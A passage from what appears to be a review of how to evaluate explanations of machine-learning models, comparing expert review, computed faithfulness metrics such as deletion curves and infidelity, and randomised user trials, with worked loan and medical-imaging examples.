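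Heatmaps are also a poor way to find some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one kind of shortcut, and reports that positive and negative images in another public COVID-19 collection differed in sharpness and contrast. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced a model's output, but sharpness can be a property of the whole image. A radiologist who saw the lungs highlighted would not know whether the model had responded to disease or to blur.

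These cases are a good reason to let experts look at explanations. They are a weaker reason to accept an explanation because experts like it, since researchers can learn what to test next from an odd heatmap but not from an ordinary one.

### Scores for matching an expert's outline

Some researchers replace the reader's eye with a localisation score, which compares a heatmap with a region that an expert has marked. The usual one is intersection over union (IoU). If $H$ is the set of image cells where the heatmap exceeds some threshold and $E$ is the set inside the expert's outline, then

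$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap E|}{|H \cup E|}$$

The score is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Suppose an expert outlines a tumour covering 40 cells and the heatmap highlights 50 cells, 30 of them inside the outline. Together the two regions cover $40 + 50 - 30 = 60$ cells, so the IoU is $30/60 = 0.5$. If the researcher raises the threshold until only 20 cells remain, all inside the outline, the IoU is $20/40$, again 0.5. The two maps get the same score even though the first extends well outside the tumour and the second covers only half of it.

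The pointing game measures how often the brightest point of a heatmap falls inside the marked region. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) also describes an "energy-based" version, which divides the heat inside the marked region by the total heat in the map and so needs no threshold. *Semantics for Global and Local Interpretation of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found that always choosing the centre of the image gave surprisingly high accuracy in the pointing game, presumably because photographers tend to put their subject there. A pointing score is therefore hard to interpret without the centre-point score for comparison.

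*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a mean IoU of 0.72 and a pointing game accuracy of 0.91 for Grad-CAM on 912 images, measured against radiologists' outlines. The heatmaps were usually in the right place. But both scores are calculated only from the heatmaps and the outlines, so they would stay the same if someone replaced the classifier and kept the old heatmaps.

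In the horse photographs, a faithful heatmap for the older classifier highlights the tag, so its IoU with an outline of the horse is 0 and it counts as a miss in the pointing game. A tracing of the horse would have an IoU of 1 and count as a hit, even though it was made without any reference to the classifier. Localisation scores therefore measure plausibility, not faithfulness, and the medical imaging review *Demystifying Artificial Intelligence* likewise lists agreement with radiologists under plausibility.

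A low score can still be informative. *Generating detailed saliency maps using model-agnostic methods* (2022) combines the pointing game with a test that alters the image and observes how the classifier responds. If a heatmap fails the pointing game but passes the alteration test, the classifier may have learned an effective but unexpected way of recognising the object.

### What a sound expert review requires

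Expert review varies widely in quality. Suh and colleagues object to relying on the one or two specialists who helped build a model, and these specialists do have an obvious interest in liking its explanations. But better designs exist, and several recent studies use parts of them.

Researchers should choose cases at random, or by another rule that they set in advance and report. Triqui and Kaid-Slimane, whose model separates two neighbouring categories of breast density, drew 100 test cases at random within each category, ignoring the model's predictions and confidence. Two radiologists judged that the Grad-CAM heatmaps fully matched the relevant tissue in 54 cases, partly matched it in 31 and did not match it in 15. Readers shown only four attractive heatmaps would not have learned about the 15 mismatches. The study also reports 87% exact agreement between the heatmaps and the radiologists'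 consensus, which is hard to reconcile with only 54 full matches. Sanchez and Yu would also let researchers focus on high-risk patients or borderline predictions, provided that they document how they chose them.

Raters should be independent and should not know which method or model produced an explanation. One of the two radiologists in the breast density study was a co-author, which Triqui and Kaid-Slimane acknowledge as a possible source of bias. In *Graph neural networks for networked analysis of gestational diabetes risk factors*, three specialists reviewed each patient's ten highest-ranked risk factors without knowing which model had ranked them or what level of risk it had predicted. They reviewed all held-out patients, so nobody had to choose examples.

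A review should also report how far the raters agree, after allowing for chance. Cohen's kappa does this for two raters:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of cases on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. If each rater approves 95% of explanations at random, they will agree on about 90% of cases, and kappa will be 0. The two breast radiologists reached 0.82, which is high.

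Agreement is often much worse. In *Hierarchical Causal Abduction* (2026), seven raters gave explanations of industrial control decisions an average of 3.29 out of 5 for accuracy. Their agreement was low, which the paper calls "expected" for complex reasoning tasks. Even if it is, an average of conflicting opinions is weak evidence of accuracy. Researchers can also check whether each rater is consistent over time. In *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, three radiologists rated a model's explanations for errors in 300 reports and rated 90 of them again about four months later, in a new random order.

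Applied studies seem to neglect control explanations most, although an approval rate is hard to interpret without them. In *A multi-task and explainable swin transformer framework for cross-scale computational pathology*, three pathologists reviewed 100 heatmaps and on average found about 86 of them consistent with their own reading. This result would be impressive if the same pathologists accepted only 20% of placebo explanations, such as heatmaps from other patients' slides, but would mean very little if they accepted 80%.

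Sanchez and Yu describe a review that did include controls. A model had suggested genes and pairs of genes that might affect a heart disease. Cardiovascular biologists judged these suggestions, along with middle-ranked and random pairs, without knowing which ones the model had ranked highly. Laboratory experiments later confirmed four of the five suggestions tested. The sample is small, and Yu helped to develop the method. The experiments tested the biology rather than the model, so they are more direct evidence for the discovery than for the explanation's faithfulness.

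### The objection that this is still opinion

Even a careful review records what experts think looks right, and radiologists are trained in breast imaging, not neural networks. Defenders can reply that medicine already relies on this kind of opinion. Radiologists supplied the correct answers in the breast density study, even though Triqui and Kaid-Slimane cite kappas of only 0.44 to 0.54 for radiologists who assess density by eye. If expert judgement is good enough to define the model's accuracy, it seems odd to dismiss it when the same experts assess a heatmap. A review with blind raters and a control also tests the explanations, because they can fail it.

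The comparison with diagnosis is limited because a radiologist who labels a mammogram can see the tissue in question, but one who approves a heatmap can't see what the network used. Blind raters and controls don't change that. Approval might still correlate with faithfulness in practice, which experiments would need to test.

Olah and Jermyn offer a different defence, that some observations are so detailed and structured that they can't be noise or an artefact of the instrument. Robert Hooke's drawings of cells under a microscope were good evidence even if he had looked at hundreds of dull samples first. On this view, a few chosen examples can be enough. But Olah and Jermyn add that the structure must not have come from another source, as it may in saliency maps. A heatmap can look structured because the photograph underneath is, in which case it reveals little about the network. For saliency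 maps, they write, "we need some other principled argument or experiment."

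## The view that explanations must be scored against the model

Many researchers who develop explanation methods think applied studies need to run the model again to test their explanations. They treat an explanation as a claim about the model. For example, "postcode contributed 0.3" is true or false of a lender's model regardless of what a loan officer thinks of it. A computer can test such claims for every applicant on file, not only for the few selected for a figure.

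Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that a claim about a network should be falsifiable, meaning that it should predict a result that could turn out otherwise. They object that researchers often assume, without checking, that an explanation method reflects meaningful properties of the model and that the examples in a paper represent the wider pattern. Looking at visualizations can't settle either question, because nobody can look at enough of them to cover all the models, inputs and settings. It also lets researchers pick favourable cases, knowingly or not, and see what they expected to see. Leavitt and Morcos value intuition as a source of hypotheses, but warn that "an unquantifiable hypothesis risks being an unfalsifiable hypothesis".

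Their worked example starts from the claim that neurons which respond to one particular feature are the "foundation" of how a network functions. No result could contradict this, because "foundation" has no definite meaning. They rework it into a prediction that disabling neurons that respond to curves should lower accuracy on round objects, and should lower it more for the neurons that respond most selectively. The claim about the brain-scan heatmaps, that the network "has learned tumour-related patterns", is also almost impossible to refute. It could be reworked into a prediction that blanking the highlighted region lowers the tumour score more than blanking an equal area elsewhere in the brain, which can be checked without a radiologist.

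In *Unifying VXAI*, a review of computational metrics, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out that a model and an explanation method can each be sound or faulty, and that judging a heatmap by its looks gives the right conclusion in only one of the four combinations. Nauta and colleagues add that small changes in settings can produce thousands of different explanations, far more than people could rate. They also cite researchers who think user studies favour simple explanations that match people's expectations over more accurate ones.

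Experimenting on a model does not by itself make a claim sound. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) apply the demand for falsifiability to research that alters the internal activity of language models, and they find that many of its claims do not meet it. In one case, researchers used chat-formatted text to identify an internal feature linked to refusing requests, but the finding did not hold for ordinary web text. A claim therefore also has to specify the inputs it is meant to cover.

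### Deletion and insertion curves

The most direct test of a feature attribution is to remove the inputs it ranks highest and see whether the output changes as much as it should. A deletion test starts with the complete case, replaces the top-ranked input with its reference value, and runs the model. It then replaces the next input as well, and continues until none of the original inputs remain. Let $x^{(k)}$ be the case with its top $k$ inputs at their reference values, and let $n$ be the number of inputs. The area under the resulting curve is

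$$A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{f(x^{(k-1)}) + f(x^{(k)})}{2}$$

If the ranking is right, the output falls early and the area is small.

For the loan applicant with high debt, the postcode and short employment, the true ranking is debt, postcode, employment. With reference values of 0, deleting the inputs in that order gives outputs of 1.0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, so the area is $(0.7 + 0.3 + 0.2)/3 = 0.40$. The officer's preferred explanation ranks employment second and postcode last, which gives outputs of 1.0, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 and an area of 0.47. The true ranking has the smaller area and so the better score, even though the officer prefers the other explanation.

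Nauta and colleagues recommend comparing the curve with the one for a random ranking. The six possible orders of the three inputs have an average area of 0.56. The officer's false explanation easily beats that average because it correctly puts debt first. An explanation that beats a random ranking therefore contains some information about the model, but it can still have the second most important input wrong.

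An insertion test works in reverse, starting with every input at its reference value and restoring the original values, most important first. A good ranking makes the output rise early, so a larger area is better. The true order gives outputs of 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 1.0, with an area of 0.73, while the officer's order gives 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0, with an area of 0.60.

For images, pixel flipping removes single pixels, and region perturbation removes patches. Some researchers save computing time by testing only a few points on the curve. Others count how many inputs they must remove before the model's decision changes. All of these tests need a reference value to replace the removed inputs, and critics object that the altered inputs may be unlike any of the model's training data.

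### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Sometimes an explanation consists of a short list of reasons rather than a full ranking. Let $S$ be the inputs on the list. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output when those inputs are absent, and sufficiency loss is the drop when only those inputs are present:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S}) \qquad \text{sufficiency loss} = f(x) - f(x_S)$$

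Here $x_{\setminus S}$ is the case with the inputs in $S$ set to their reference values, and $x_S$ is the case with all the other inputs set to their reference values. A good list has high comprehensiveness and a sufficiency loss near zero.

Suppose the lender has to give each applicant two reasons. By Shapley value, the top two are debt and postcode. Without them the score falls from 1.0 to 0.2, so comprehensiveness is 0.8. With only those two the score stays at 1.0, so the sufficiency loss is 0. The officer's reasons are debt and employment, which give a comprehensiveness of 0.6 and a sufficiency loss of 0.4. If the lender gave only one reason, it would be debt in both explanations and their scores would be identical, so a study has to report how many reasons each explanation contains.

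Nauta and colleagues describe yes-or-no versions of these tests. The deletion check tests whether the model's decision changes when the listed inputs are removed, and the preservation check tests whether it stays the same when only those inputs remain. These versions can fail to distinguish a false explanation from the true one. If the lender refuses everyone who scores above 0.5, the officer's false explanation passes both checks, because removing debt and employment lowers the score to 0.4 and keeping only those two leaves it at 0.6.

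Even the graded scores are of little use for judging an explanation that lists very many features. A heatmap that highlights the whole image will have perfect sufficiency and high comprehensiveness, but it doesn't show which parts mattered. Nauta and colleagues therefore treat these checks as measures of completeness rather than correctness.

### Infidelity

A deletion curve depends only on the order of the inputs. An explanation that gave debt 0.79 and postcode 0.01 would score exactly as well as the true one. Infidelity tests the numbers themselves by treating the attributions as a prediction of how far the output will fall. If $\phi$ is the list of attributions and $I$ is the list of amounts that a random alteration subtracts from the inputs, infidelity is the average squared error of that prediction:

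$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(I^{\top}\phi - (f(x) - f(x - I))\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

In the loan example every input is 1 and every reference value is 0, so $I^{\top}\phi$ is the sum of the attributions of the deleted inputs. We give equal weight to the eight possible sets of deleted inputs, including the empty set. For the Shapley values, this sum differs from the actual drop in score only when exactly one of debt and postcode is deleted. For debt alone the sum is 0.5 but the score drops by 0.6, and for postcode alone the sum is 0.3 but the score drops by 0.4. The average squared error is 0.005 rather than zero because of the combined effect of debt and postcode.

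The officer's explanation makes larger errors. It predicts no change when the postcode is removed, but the score falls by 0.4. It also predicts a fall of 0.3 when employment is removed, but the score does not change. Its infidelity is 0.05, ten times that of the other explanation.

These scores can also distinguish between the two models that the officer could not tell apart, $f$ and the alternative $g = 0.2 + 0.5D + 0.3J$, which ignores postcode.

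| Metric | Better score | $f$: debt 0.5, postcode 0.3 | $f$: debt 0.5, employment 0.3 | $g$: debt 0.5, postcode 0.3 | $g$: debt 0.5, employment 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area | Lower | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.43 |
| Insertion area | Higher | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Comprehensiveness, top two | Higher | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Sufficiency loss, top two | Lower | 0 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0 |
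| Infidelity | Lower | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0 |

The explanation that names the postcode scores better than the alternative on every metric when the model is $f$, and worse when the model is $g$.

### Stability under small input changes

If two applicants are nearly identical and the model treats them alike, their explanations should be nearly identical too. Max-sensitivity measures the largest change in the explanation $\phi(x)$ within some small distance $r$ of the original case:

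$$\text{max-sensitivity} = \max_{\lVert x' - x\rVert \le r} \lVert \phi(x') - \phi(x)\rVert$$

Suppose the lender recorded debt on a scale from 0 to 1, and the applicant's debt fell from 1 to 0.9. The Shapley value for debt would fall from 0.5 to 0.45, and the value for postcode from 0.3 to 0.29. If only debt can vary, and by no more than 0.1, this is the largest possible change in the explanation, and max-sensitivity is about 0.05. A real model's input can be altered in too many ways to try them all, so software tries a random sample. The local Lipschitz estimate, a related metric, divides the change in the explanation by the change in the input.

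Researchers should first check that the model's output stayed about the same, because if it changed a lot, the explanation should change too. They also have to choose a measure of similarity. Nauta and colleagues found many in use, including rank correlation and the overlap between the top few features.

A stable explanation can still be false. If the lender gave every applicant the officer's three numbers without consulting the model, max-sensitivity would be a perfect 0. Stability is useful for rejecting erratic explanation methods, but it has to accompany a test of faithfulness.

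### Randomising the model's parameters

An explanation of a model should change when the model does. The parameter randomisation test checks this by replacing the trained parameters with random ones, computing the explanation again for the same input, and measuring how similar the two explanations are. A common measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which for $n$ inputs without ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

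where $d_i$ is the difference between input $i$'s ranks in the two explanations. A value near 1 is a bad sign, because it means that the explanation barely depends on what the model learned.

Suppose a random draw swapped the roles of debt and employment in the loan model. The Shapley values for debt, postcode and employment would change from 0.5, 0.3 and 0 to 0, 0.3 and 0.5. The rank differences are 2, 0 and 2, so the rank correlation is $\rho = 1 - 48/24 = -1$. The officer's list, which doesn't depend on the model, would stay the same and give a correlation of 1. Several saliency methods have failed this test on image classifiers.

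In a neural network, the researcher can randomise one layer at a time or randomise layers cumulatively. Nauta and colleagues advise repeating the test with several random draws, in case the two explanations resemble each other by chance. They also stress that passing is necessary but not sufficient, because an explanation can change with the model and still misdescribe it.

A related test randomises the data. The researcher shuffles the "tumour" and "no tumour" labels in a copy of the training set and trains a new model on it. A large network can memorise the shuffled labels, but it can't learn any real relationship between scans and tumours from them, so its explanations for new scans should differ from the original model's. This test requires a full training run, whereas randomising the parameters takes seconds.

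### Synthetic data with a known answer

Researchers can create cases like the loan model, where the right explanation is known. They apply the explanation method to a model simple enough to read, then compare the explanation with what the model does. Nauta and colleagues call this a white box check.

Researchers can also build a dataset in which only certain features matter and train an ordinary black-box model on it. One group generated pictures of flowers whose classes differed only in colour, then measured whether the explanations pointed to the coloured part. The score can be any measure of agreement between the heatmap and that part, such as intersection over union. It resembles the localisation score from an expert's outline, except that the marked region is what the model had to use, provided that the model learned the intended rule.

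Nauta and colleagues suggest checking this by reporting the model's accuracy, which should be almost perfect, but accuracy is not always enough. Suppose a researcher generates data on loan applicants in which refusals depend only on debt and postcode, but the applicants with high debt are exactly those with short employment. A model that used employment instead of debt would be just as accurate, yet a faithful explanation of it would be marked wrong because the answer key lists debt.

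Lee and colleagues describe the same difficulty with a translation model. If every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor, a neuron that responds to both could represent either the profession or the gender. They would test it on examples such as female doctors or men who are not doctors. The designer of a synthetic dataset can avoid the problem by making the features vary independently.

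In their review, Dembinsky and colleagues found that tests on data with a known answer are the most widely proposed kind, with 119 references. However, this count combines synthetic data with human-annotated data, and they warn that human annotations tend to measure plausibility, so the number of real faithfulness tests must be smaller than 119.

### Twelve properties and seven

Because each metric covers only part of what people want from an explanation, Nauta and colleagues recommend using several. They organise the choice around twelve properties:

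| Property | Meaning | Example of a computed test |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | The explanation is true of the model | Deletion curve |
| Completeness | It covers enough of the model's behaviour | Preservation check |
| Consistency | Identical inputs get identical explanations | Compare two models with identical outputs |
| Continuity | Similar inputs get similar explanations | Small changes to the input |
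| Contrastivity | It distinguishes this output from others | Compare explanations for two classes |
| Covariate complexity | Its features make sense to people | Match features to labelled concepts |
| Compactness | It is short | Count the features |
| Composition | Its format is clear | Compare generated images with real ones |
| Confidence | It includes accurate information about uncertainty | Compare stated uncertainty with actual errors |
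| Context | It suits the user's needs | Estimate how hard its advice is to follow |
| Coherence | It agrees with prior knowledge | Overlap with an expert's outline |
| Controllability | The user can interact with it | Measure improvement after feedback |

Only correctness and completeness directly concern how well an explanation matches the model, and several of the other properties can conflict with these two. For example, the officer's explanation of the loan model is more coherent than the true one, and a complete explanation of a large network would be far from compact. Nauta and colleagues accept such trade-offs as long as authors justify them, and suggest reporting a profile of scores instead of calling a model "explainable" or not.

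A study could still do well on three or four properties on the list without testing correctness, by reporting a short, stable heatmap that matches the expert's outline. Readers could also mistake "fidelity" for correctness because of its name. Nauta and colleagues use the term for how often a simple stand-in model gives the same output as the original, and they point out that the two can agree on every output for different reasons.

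Dembinsky and colleagues built a newer framework, VXAI, from a larger search. They reviewed 1,459 papers, read 866 in full, and found 362 that introduced a metric or a variant of one. These contained more than 400 metrics, which they merged into 41 groups. Their seven criteria are parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity, consistency and efficiency. Here "fidelity" does mean faithfulness, and it includes completeness. They left out properties, such as controllability, that a computer can't score without users.

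Nauta and colleagues' framework includes, as part of consistency, the requirement that two models with identical outputs have identical explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues reject this requirement because the models may work differently inside. Shapley values with fixed reference values satisfy it automatically, since they are calculated only from the model's outputs. The objection seems right for methods that read a network's internal activity.

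VXAI also sorts metrics by how much they interfere with the model. The 13 groups at one end use only the explanation and the input, for example by counting the features. Because these metrics don't involve the model, it is hard to see how they could test a claim about it, yet VXAI lists some of them as measures of fidelity. Deletion tests are in the middle because they alter the input but not the model. Parameter randomisation and synthetic data are at the other end. They show whether a method works in general, but Dembinsky and colleagues note that only tests on the original model assess the explanations produced in use.

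The framework helps more with finding a metric than with interpreting its result. Twenty-five of the 41 groups apply to feature attributions, and 18 measure fidelity directly, but few have a threshold for a good score. Dembinsky and colleagues did not test the metrics against each other, which they list as future work.

### Toolkits that run the metrics

Applied researchers can run most of these tests with existing software. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023) built *Quantus*, a free Python library, because authors kept inventing their own evaluations, with settings that made the results hard to compare. It had 27 metrics at publication, when three other explanation libraries offered one or two each. Nine of the 27 tested faithfulness. The rest covered robustness, localisation, complexity, randomisation and "axiomatic" properties, such as whether the attributions add up correctly. *Decoding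 the Multimodal Maze* (2025), a review of models that combine several types of data, uses the same six categories.

The library has grown since then. Ecosyste.ms' *quantus*, which reproduces the project's own description, lists more than 35 metrics and support for images, time series and tables. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*, version 0.6.0 processes cases in batches for several faithfulness metrics and adds initial support for text classifiers from Hugging Face, a widely used model library. The project reports a twelvefold speed-up from batching. As of its December 2025 update, Good First Issue's *understandable-machine-intelligence-lab/Quantus* listed the latest code change as 21 July 2025.

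The Quantus developers warn that the metrics' original authors have not verified these implementations, and that a metric may not measure what its author claimed. Metric names can also be misleading. The "Sufficiency" metric in Quantus measures whether cases with similar explanations get the same label, which is different from sufficiency in the loan example. An earlier release also changed how the software rescales attributions by default, so anyone who reports a score should name the version and the settings.

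OpenXAI, another open-source toolkit, focuses on feature attributions for tabular data such as credit records. It provides datasets, trained models, and metrics for faithfulness and stability, including synthetic data for which the correct explanation is known. This makes it convenient for comparing explanation methods, but a lender that wants to check its own model still has to run the tests on that model.

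### What an applied team would need

For the basic tests, a team needs things it already has if it has published a heatmap. Quantus' *Getting Started* lists a model, some inputs, their labels and the explanations. The model must be available to run, because a file of saved predictions doesn't show what happens when an input changes. Some tests require more:

| Test | What the team must add |
|---|---|
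| Deletion, insertion, comprehensiveness, sufficiency | Reference values |
| Infidelity | A rule for drawing random alterations |
| Stability | Code that explains altered inputs |
| Parameter randomisation | Access to the parameters, and the explanation code |
| Label shuffling | The training data and another training run |
| Synthetic data | A way to generate the data, and another training run |

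Quantus works with models written in PyTorch or TensorFlow, the two main frameworks for neural networks. A lender that uses a collection of decision trees may have to write its own deletion test, but the test is a short loop that replaces an input, runs the model and records the output.

Choosing the settings takes more thought. Quantus' *User guidelines* warn against "throwing" metrics at explanations and name three choices that often have a large effect: how the test alters inputs, whether and how it rescales the attributions, and whether it ignores their signs. In the loan example, changing the reference postcode from 0 to 1 gives both the true and the false ranking a deletion area of 0.50. Hedström and colleagues recommend checking how such settings change the ranking of explanation methods, which their library can do.

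The team also needs a baseline for its score, at minimum a random ranking. For images, Leavitt and Morcos recommend an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines shapes without using the model. If its outlines do as well as the heatmaps in a deletion test, the heatmaps have given the reader no information specific to the network. Dembinsky and colleagues recommend using several complementary metrics with different reasonable settings, and prioritizing fidelity when in doubt. It helps to fix these choices before looking at the results, because reporting only the best of ten metrics is as selective as showing only the best examples.

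Scoring explanations against the model takes little computation. The brain tumour study by Alkharaan and colleagues had a trained network, 1,000 held-out slices and working Grad-CAM code. For a heatmap of 14 by 14 cells, a complete deletion curve takes 197 runs of the network per slice, including one on the intact image. All 1,000 slices would take 197,000 runs, and a random ranking for comparison would roughly double that. A single modern graphics card could probably do all the runs in an afternoon.

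## The view that explanations must be tested on people doing tasks

A deletion test can show that the loan model uses the postcode, but not whether a loan officer who sees "postcode 0.3" will make better decisions. Some researchers think this second question is the one that matters, because people want explanations in order to use them. They would give people a task, show an explanation to only some of them, and measure who does better.

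Miller and colleagues made an early version of this argument in 2017, warning that AI researchers were building explanations for themselves instead of for the intended users. Suh and colleagues report that Miller's group surveyed 23 workshop papers and found that none included empirical testing and only four cited relevant social science. In *Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) argue that the ultimate goal of explainable AI is to meet society's needs, and that computational metrics alone can't measure whether it does.

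Jessica Hullman, in *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, asks researchers who propose an explanation method to name a task it improves and say how they expect people to use it. Moshkovitz and colleagues used a language model to survey conference papers and found that only 11% formally defined what the explanation was supposed to achieve.

### Explanations as a means to an end

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, express this demand mathematically. They imagine an ideal decision-maker who sees everything in a case file and knows exactly how it relates to the outcome. They prove that this person gains nothing from an explanation calculated from the file and the model's prediction, because the explanation adds no information about the outcome to what is already in the file. Real people may still benefit, because they don't extract all of that information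 on their own.

It follows that the ideal decision-maker's score is a ceiling on what anyone can achieve with the explanation. Before running an experiment, a researcher can compare that ceiling with the score from treating every case alike:

$$\Delta = R_X - R_{\varnothing}$$

Here $R_X$ is the ideal decision-maker's average score with the file, and $R_{\varnothing}$ is the best average score without looking at any file. Suppose 90% of a lender's applicants repay, and even a perfect reading of the files would give the right decision for only 91%. Approving everyone is right 90% of the time, so $\Delta$ is one percentage point. If an explanation has no effect in that setting, the task may be to blame. (An officer who does worse than 90% could gain more than a point, but simply telling the officer the repayment rate might do as much good.)

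Guo and colleagues calculate $\Delta$ for deciding whether to perform a biopsy, using hospital records and chest X-rays. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and skipping the biopsy scores 0.5. They get about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline score, so there is room for an explanation to help.

Their second check measures how much better the ideal decision-maker would do with the file than with only the decisions people made without the explanation. If the difference is small, people already use most of the available information. Guo and colleagues recommend a randomised experiment only after both checks. The experiment compares people's average score with and without the explanation. The checks help researchers interpret a null result, which could otherwise mean that the explanation was bad, the task left no room for improvement, or people needed no help.

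The ceiling's accuracy depends on the data used to calculate it. A doctor may know things about a patient that the file doesn't record, and with images or long texts the calculation can overfit and make the ideal score look perfect. Guo and colleagues offer corrections for both problems, but an applied team would need some statistical skill to use them.

### Predicting the model and making decisions

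Forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output, is the most direct test of whether an explanation helps them understand the model. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it with 200 participants in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*. Each participant saw plots of data over time, with some regions highlighted as the explanation, and predicted which of two classes a simulated AI would choose. Participants learned the AI's answer after each of the first 20 predictions but not after the next 20, and their score was the share of those last 20 that matched the AI's output. Baer and colleagues registered their hypotheses, sample size and analysis plan in advance, so they couldn't choose a favourable analysis after seeing the data.

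A high score in forward simulation doesn't always mean that people understand the model. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) points out that people who are good at a task will often agree with an accurate network. If a person and a model each sort photographs into two classes with 95% accuracy and make their errors independently, they will agree on about 90% of photographs, even if the person ignores the explanation. Baer and colleagues avoided this problem by using artificial data that participants had no prior way to classify. A researcher with real data can include a group that sees no explanations and report results separately for cases that the model gets wrong.

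In a harder version, people predict what the model will do after one input changes. If the loan applicant moved out of the postcode, an officer who relied on the Shapley values would misjudge the new score by 0.1, while one who relied on the false explanation would expect no change and be wrong by 0.4. This test also suits a refused applicant who wants to know what would have changed the decision.

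A loan officer's job is to decide who gets a loan, not to predict what the model will say, so the most relevant measure is how accurately the officer and model together predict whether applicants repay. Researchers can test this on old applications for which the lender knows the outcome, although it usually knows this only for applicants it approved. They also need to compare the result with the model's accuracy alone, because the model might do better without the officer.

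Accuracy can hide how people arrived at it, so researchers also measure reliance. Suppose a model classifies 100 files as "will repay" or "won't repay" and gets 80 right. An officer who rejects a wrong output therefore makes the right decision. The following invented results show why more reliance is not necessarily better:

| Condition | Right outputs followed (of 80) | Wrong outputs followed (of 20) | Overall reliance | Correct decisions |
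|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 68 | 8 | 76% | 80% |
| Explanation that persuades | 76 | 16 | 92% | 80% |
| Explanation that helps find errors | 74 | 6 | 80% | 88% |

The persuasive explanation makes officers follow the model much more often without improving their decisions. A study that reported only overall reliance would rank it first. Only the last explanation makes reliance more appropriate, because officers follow more of the right outputs and fewer of the wrong ones. To measure this, a study needs enough cases in which the model is wrong. If the model is 98% accurate, a random sample of 50 files will contain about one error, so the researcher has to add more files that the model gets wrong and adjust for this when calculating overall accuracy.

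### Why ratings of satisfaction and trust are weaker

Many studies ask people whether the explanation was clear or whether they trust the model, instead of testing them on a task. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, reviewed 97 papers with human evaluations and grouped the measures into trust, understanding, usability and the joint performance of people and AI. A questionnaire can cover the first three in a few minutes, but measuring performance requires a task with known answers.

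High trust is good only if the model is reliable. In the invented example, officers who saw the persuasive explanation would probably have reported more trust, although they followed twice as many wrong outputs. Ratings of understanding are similarly flawed, because people can feel that they understand a model when they don't. Baer and colleagues found that participants' ratings correlated with their success at predicting the AI only when the explanations were completely correct. A researcher who doesn't yet know whether the explanations are correct can't assume that this correlation holds.

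Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) also object to the usual comparison. They say most studies survey people with and without an explanation, and they believe almost any explanation will seem better than none. Researchers would then learn little about the particular explanation from a good rating.

Ratings can help predict whether people will use a tool, and they can show a designer what to fix. If radiologists find an explanation confusing or slow, they may switch it off, and then its effect on accuracy in the trial won't matter much. But ratings are poor evidence that the tool improves anyone's decisions.

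### A trial with four arms

A sound trial randomly assigns people to at least four conditions, or "arms". In the first they work without AI, in the second they also see the model's prediction, in the third they see the prediction and a placebo explanation, and in the fourth they see the prediction and the real explanation. Each comparison answers a different question:

| Comparison | What the difference measures |
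|---|---|
| Prediction only against no AI | The effect of the prediction |
| Placebo against prediction only | The effect of showing anything that looks like an explanation |
| Real explanation against placebo | The effect of what the explanation contains |
| Real explanation against prediction only | The total effect of adding the explanation |

The placebo must look like the real explanation but carry no information about how the model handled the case. For a scan, it could be another patient's heatmap. For a loan, it could be another applicant's three numbers, rescaled to add up to this applicant's score. The comparison fails if loan officers can see that something is wrong with the placebo.

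Guo and colleagues reanalysed a study in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. LIME heatmaps raised people's accuracy by about 10 percentage points, while heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by about 7. Without the placebo arm, a reader would probably have credited LIME with all 10 points. The prediction-only arm is still necessary because a placebo can mislead people. If the placebo lowers accuracy, an explanation that beats it may still be no better than showing the prediction alone.

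The participants and cases in a test should resemble those in the intended use. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (AIhub, 2023) describes a trial in which fraud analysts saw a model's prediction either alone or with an explanation from LIME, SHAP or a third method. Such trials take a long time to run, which AIhub presents as one of the main lessons of the work. A medical trial would normally use past cases, because doctors should not be given placebo explanations for patients they are treating.

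*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* suggests running successive studies, as in medicine, where a drug has to succeed in small trials before it enters a large one. An applied team could start with a cheap forward simulation, which tests whether an explanation helps lay people predict a model's output, and recruit specialists only if it does. This saves money, but an explanation that fails the first test might still help a specialist find the model's errors.

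### How many judgements a trial needs

Suppose officers make the right decision in 70% of cases with the prediction only, and the lender wants to detect a rise to 75% with the explanation. Peters and Carman, in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, describe the usual conventions. The researcher accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and wants 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With $p_1 = 0.70$ and $p_2 = 0.75$, the number of independent judgements in each arm is

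$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.3975}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}250$$

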